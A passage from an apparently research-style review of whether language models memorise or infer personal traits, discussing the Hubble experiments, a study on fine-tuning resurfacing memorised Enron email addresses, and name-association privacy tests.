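Competition could still be part of the explanation if the larger model also learns more about the traits. Suppose that memorised lines make the persona fall by 2.3 under the 1B model and 4.6 under the 8B model, while evidence in the chat raises it by 0.2 and 3.0 respectively. The net falls are then 2.1 and 1.6, so the persona falls less under the 8B model despite the stronger competition. A larger gain under the 8B model is plausible because that model did learn to link some personas to usernames.

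Another possibility is that the larger model keeps the chats more separate from other text. Huang and colleagues found that common training text interfered less with rare tasks in larger models. If memorised chats also interfere less with other text in a larger model, the 8B model could memorise a chat well without applying its wording or form to a list of traits. This would favour the hypothesis about form, or a version of the damage hypothesis in which the damage affects only text resembling the chats.

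Based on the published results, the form of chat turns seems to be the best single explanation for the difference between model sizes. Competition better explains any fall that depends on a person's own number of copies. Both may have contributed, and the difference in training length may have added to the gap between the two corpora.

Plotting a persona's log-likelihood token by token, under both the perturbed and the standard models, would help separate these causes. A loss of likelihood at the first token would suggest competition from memorised lines, losses between sentences would suggest the form of chat turns, and small losses throughout would suggest a general change in the model's predictions.

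### Whether an unlikely trait can still be in the model

A model may have memorised a trait even if it gives that trait a low likelihood. In Hubble, the 8B model could sometimes pick the right username for a persona. Later training can also make memorised details easier to recover, as reinforcement learning did for Enron email addresses.

In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron collection, then on unrelated text until direct questions recovered fewer of the addresses. Fine-tuning without any real private records then raised recovery by 6 to 21 percentage points in six models with about 0.1 to 4 billion parameters.

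The most useful comparison involves two versions of GPT-2 Medium, only one of which had trained on the 100 addresses in the test. Li and colleagues applied exactly the same changes to the weights of both:

| | Before the later fine-tuning | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Model that had trained on the addresses | 42% | 63% |
| Model that had not | 13% | 13% |

The second model could produce 13 per cent of the addresses without having trained on them, presumably because many addresses follow from a person's name. Fine-tuning did not improve its guesses. The gain in the first model therefore depended on its earlier training on those addresses. The share of addresses the first model recovered also rose, to 57 per cent, when the fine-tuning data contained none of the people in the test or their addresses.

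The effect was much weaker when the link between the two items was random. It was almost absent after unlearning, which is further training meant to suppress particular information. In one such case, recovery rose from 71.0 to 71.3 per cent, and with stronger unlearning it stayed at 32.0 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that low recovery from direct questions does not show whether the information is gone or still intact inside the model.

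*Sleeping Secrets* shows that a model can hold more than its outputs show, but it is weak evidence that the Hubble models hold hidden traits. Unlike the email addresses, the traits were never in the training data, so a model would have had to infer a trait before it could store it. The Hubble usernames are also random, and later fine-tuning did little to recover random links.

A similar experiment on Hubble could settle more of the question. Researchers could fine-tune a perturbed model and its standard counterpart to describe chat participants, using personas of people outside the test. They could then score both models on the personas of people whose chats the perturbed model had memorised. If both models improved, that would mean they had learned what personas look like. If the perturbed model improved more, and the extra improvement appeared only for the correct usernames, that would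 be evidence that it had stored something about those people.

### When a likely trait is only a guess

Conversely, a model can give a trait a high likelihood without having learned it about the person. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) built a tool that checks which personal details a model connects with a name. For each of 50 features, the tool uses up to five short sentences that state the detail in different ways. Staufer and Morehouse tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on the names of 303 ordinary residents of the European Union. The model was right at least 60 per cent of the time for 11 features, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken.

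They warn that such a test can confuse knowledge of the person with a plausible inference or an arbitrary answer. A name often suggests someone's gender and country, and the country suggests their languages and perhaps their hair colour. They also report that accuracy remained high for less common traits, such as blue eyes. But blue eyes, though rare worldwide, are common in parts of Europe, so a model could guess them from a Scandinavian name.

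The usernames in Hubble are random, which rules out this kind of guess. An accuracy of 34 per cent in choosing among 10 usernames is therefore better evidence of a link learned from training data than 60 per cent accuracy on the hair colour of people with real names. The distinction also matters for privacy rights. In the study, 72 per cent of participants wanted control over what models associate with their names. Deleting someone's records from the training data could remove what a model had learned about them, but would not stop it from guessing their gender from their name.

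### A trait in the weights and a trait inferred from the prompt

A model can also infer a trait from a chat in its prompt without having stored anything about the person. Staufer and Morehouse cite earlier work showing that language models can infer sensitive traits from seemingly harmless text when they have enough context. The model then only has to connect the speaker's words in the prompt with a description. When the prompt contains only a username, the model also has to retrieve the relevant information from its weights.

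In priming experiments, Sun and colleagues found a much weaker relation between how surprising a keyword was and later priming when they put the text in the prompt than when they trained the model on it, although the relation remained visible for some keywords. Results from one situation therefore don't reliably predict results from the other.

For Hubble, adding the chat to the prompt would help show where the inference fails. One could score a persona under the standard model after the chat and after an unrelated chat of the same length, since any chat could make the persona's style more familiar. If the persona is no more likely after its own chat, the model either cannot draw the inference or has too little evidence, and memorising that chat is unlikely to help. If the chat makes the persona more likely when it is in the prompt but not when it is memorised, the problem lies in storing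 the information or retrieving it from a username.

The two situations can also combine. If a model can reproduce a memorised chat, its next predictions will depend on that chat, and the model or a human reader can then infer the traits from it. The persona could be very unlikely given the username alone, yet easy to infer once the model has reproduced the chat. Whether this works in Hubble depends on how much of a chat the models can reproduce from a username, which Wei and colleagues did not report.
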